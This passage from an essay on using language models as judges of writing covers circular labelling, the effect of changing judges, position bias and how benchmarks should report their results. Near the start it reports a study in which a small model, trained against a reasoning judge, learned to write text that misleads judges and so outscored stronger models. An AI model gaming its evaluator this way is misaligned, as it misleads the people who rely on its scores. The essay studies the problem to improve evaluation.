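Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, showed how misleading such a score can be. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples it had scored, and then used the smaller judges to reward other models during training. The trained models' rewards kept rising while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell, except when the smaller judge reasoned, in which case the gold-standard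 scores rose too.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, was one of those trained against a reasoning judge. It scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5. It scored this high because it had learned to produce text that misleads judges, not because it had become a better writer than those models.

Using a separate judge for the final test didn't prevent the problem, since GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. The result also gives a reason to question the success of reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues found that direct judges usually trained better writers, while Liu and colleagues found the reverse, but both studies relied on another model to decide which writer was better.

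Error rates measured on ordinary text couldn't have corrected this score. Suppose GPT-4.1 normally picked a model's text in 85% of pairs where it was better and in 15% of pairs where it was worse. The corrected win rate would be (0.896 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or 107%. An impossible figure is at least a sign that the error rates don't apply. If the model's texts had misled the judge less often, the corrected figure would have looked normal. Having people read a few dozen of the winning texts is a more reliable check.

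### When another judge supplies the labels

The gold-standard judge in that experiment, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the smaller judges' training data and also graded the models trained with those judges, as Gold did for Raychev and colleagues. The results therefore measure how highly gpt-oss-120b rates the models' output, and readers might rate it differently.

The same circularity affects tests of judges. Suppose a labelling model is right about readers' preferences 75% of the time, and a new judge agrees with its labels 90% of the time. The new judge could be right between 65% and 85% of the time, depending on how many of its disagreements correct the labelling model's mistakes. A perfect judge would score only 75% on this test, less than a judge that copied all the labelling model's mistakes.

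selfhypnosis-ai tested its writing judge in this way, using Claude's preferences as the correct answers. It controlled for length and averaged over both orders, which makes the test fairer, but a high score would still show only that the judge shares Claude's taste.

Some tests mix human and machine labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studies judges of code quality using 54 sets of files. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated to match the experts scored the other 39. A judge that agreed with every machine label but only eight of the 15 human ones would still reach 87% agreement overall. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Reporting agreement separately for the two groups would show how much this matters, though 15 human labels are too few for a precise figure.

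### What happens when the judge changes

Rerunning a benchmark with a different judge is an easy way to find out how much the scores depend on the original judge. *POLARIS* did this for five models, replacing the Gemini judges with Claude Sonnet 5 and keeping the texts the same. The table shows the quality scores on LongBench-Write, a 60-prompt test of long-form writing.

| Writer | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Change |
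|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 83.6 | −14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.8 | 74.6 | −21.2 |
| POLARIS-9B | 90.2 | 75.0 | −15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.3 | 67.4 | −17.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.1 | 60.2 | −14.9 |

An absolute score therefore means little unless the judge is named. A score of 84 would rank a model first in this group if Sonnet 5 were the judge, but second to last if Gemini were.

The order changed less. Only Gemma and POLARIS-9B, the project's own model, swapped places. Gemma lost the most when Sonnet 5 replaced Gemini as judge, so Gemini may have favoured Gemma because both are Google models. One model on 60 prompts isn't enough to establish that.

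Pairwise comparisons on EQ-Bench's creative prompts gave similar results. The researchers report the same order under both judges, but their table shows Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B swapping third and fourth place. The swap matters little, because the two models were only three Elo points apart under Gemini 3 Flash.

POLARIS-9B led Qwen3.5-27B by 149 Elo points with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and by 79 with Sonnet 5, which correspond to winning about 70% and 61% of comparisons. POLARIS-9B was trained using Gemini 3 Flash's scores, which may be why its lead was larger with that judge. When two human raters compared the models on 20 prompts from EQ-Bench and LongBench-Write, POLARIS-9B won 51% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 41% to 61%.

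So both judges preferred POLARIS-9B more strongly than people did. The human test was small, and the raters agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.36), so the true gap could be close to Sonnet 5's estimate. But if the two judges share a bias, researchers can't detect it by switching between them or remove it by averaging their scores.

A stronger model isn't always the better replacement judge. When the two stories in a pair had similar rubric scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders only 31% of the time, compared with 58% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Random guessing would give the same verdict 50% of the time, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must often have chosen a story by its position.

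Judges and people can also prefer a model at similar rates. On FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained in *Rubric Curriculum RL* to the original in 74% of comparisons. Three people with creative writing experience preferred it in 70.5% of 500 pairs, some from other benchmarks. This was a large improvement to one model, which is easier to detect than a small difference between two strong ones. Similar rates also don't show that the judge and the people preferred the same stories.

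### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark that covers several kinds of writing should report the judge's reliability separately for each, since judges' accuracy and even their order can change from task to task. In an invented example, an entry for short fiction might read:

The judge picked A over B in 66% of 2,000 pairs. Readers labelled a random sample of 300 of these pairs and preferred A in 40%. The judge picked A in 90% of the pairs where readers preferred A and in 50% of the rest. After correcting for the judge's errors, A's win rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 45%.

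From those few lines, a reader could see that the judge has the ranking backwards. They could also see that most of the precision comes from the human labels, because without the judge the interval would be only about half a point wider at each end.

The entry should also describe the readers and include how often they agreed with each other and how many ties they called. If a model supplied any of the labels, the benchmark should identify the model and report results based on its labels separately.

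To make scores comparable over time, benchmark maintainers should also name the exact version of the judge, publish its instructions, and give the formula that turns verdicts into a score. They should report how often the verdict changes when the texts swap places, and calculate margins of error from the number of prompts instead of the number of verdicts. When they replace the judge, they should regrade some of the old texts with the new one.

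New systems need fresh human labels, especially if their developers trained them with a judge. If a task has no such labels, researchers can still publish the benchmark result, but they should call the figure the judge's preference rate and leave "quality" out of the heading.
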